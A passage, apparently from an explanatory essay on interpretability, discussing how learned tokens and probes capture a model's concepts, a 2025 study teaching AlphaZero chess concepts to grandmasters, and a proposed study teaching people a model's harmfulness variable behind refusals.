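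These new words get their meaning from examples that people choose, just as a probe gets its target from labels. A word trained on a benchmark's harmful prompts would therefore stand for whatever the training examples had in common for the model. That might be the benchmark's category, the model's closest concept or a spurious correlation. The model's explanation could help show which, but it is also model output and needs the same kind of test.

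Teaching people a model's concept is harder, because nobody can add a token to a person's vocabulary. The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that represented ideas absent from human games. They kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried some new positions. All four did better on the new positions, but the study was too small to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than practice.

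The grandmasters didn't need a word for what they had learned. The researchers could test them because chess positions have better and worse moves. Researchers could run a similar study on refusals by showing people prompts on which a model's harmfulness variable and the labels disagree, then asking them to predict the variable's value on new prompts. If their predictions improved, they would have learned something about the model's concept, even if no one could define it.
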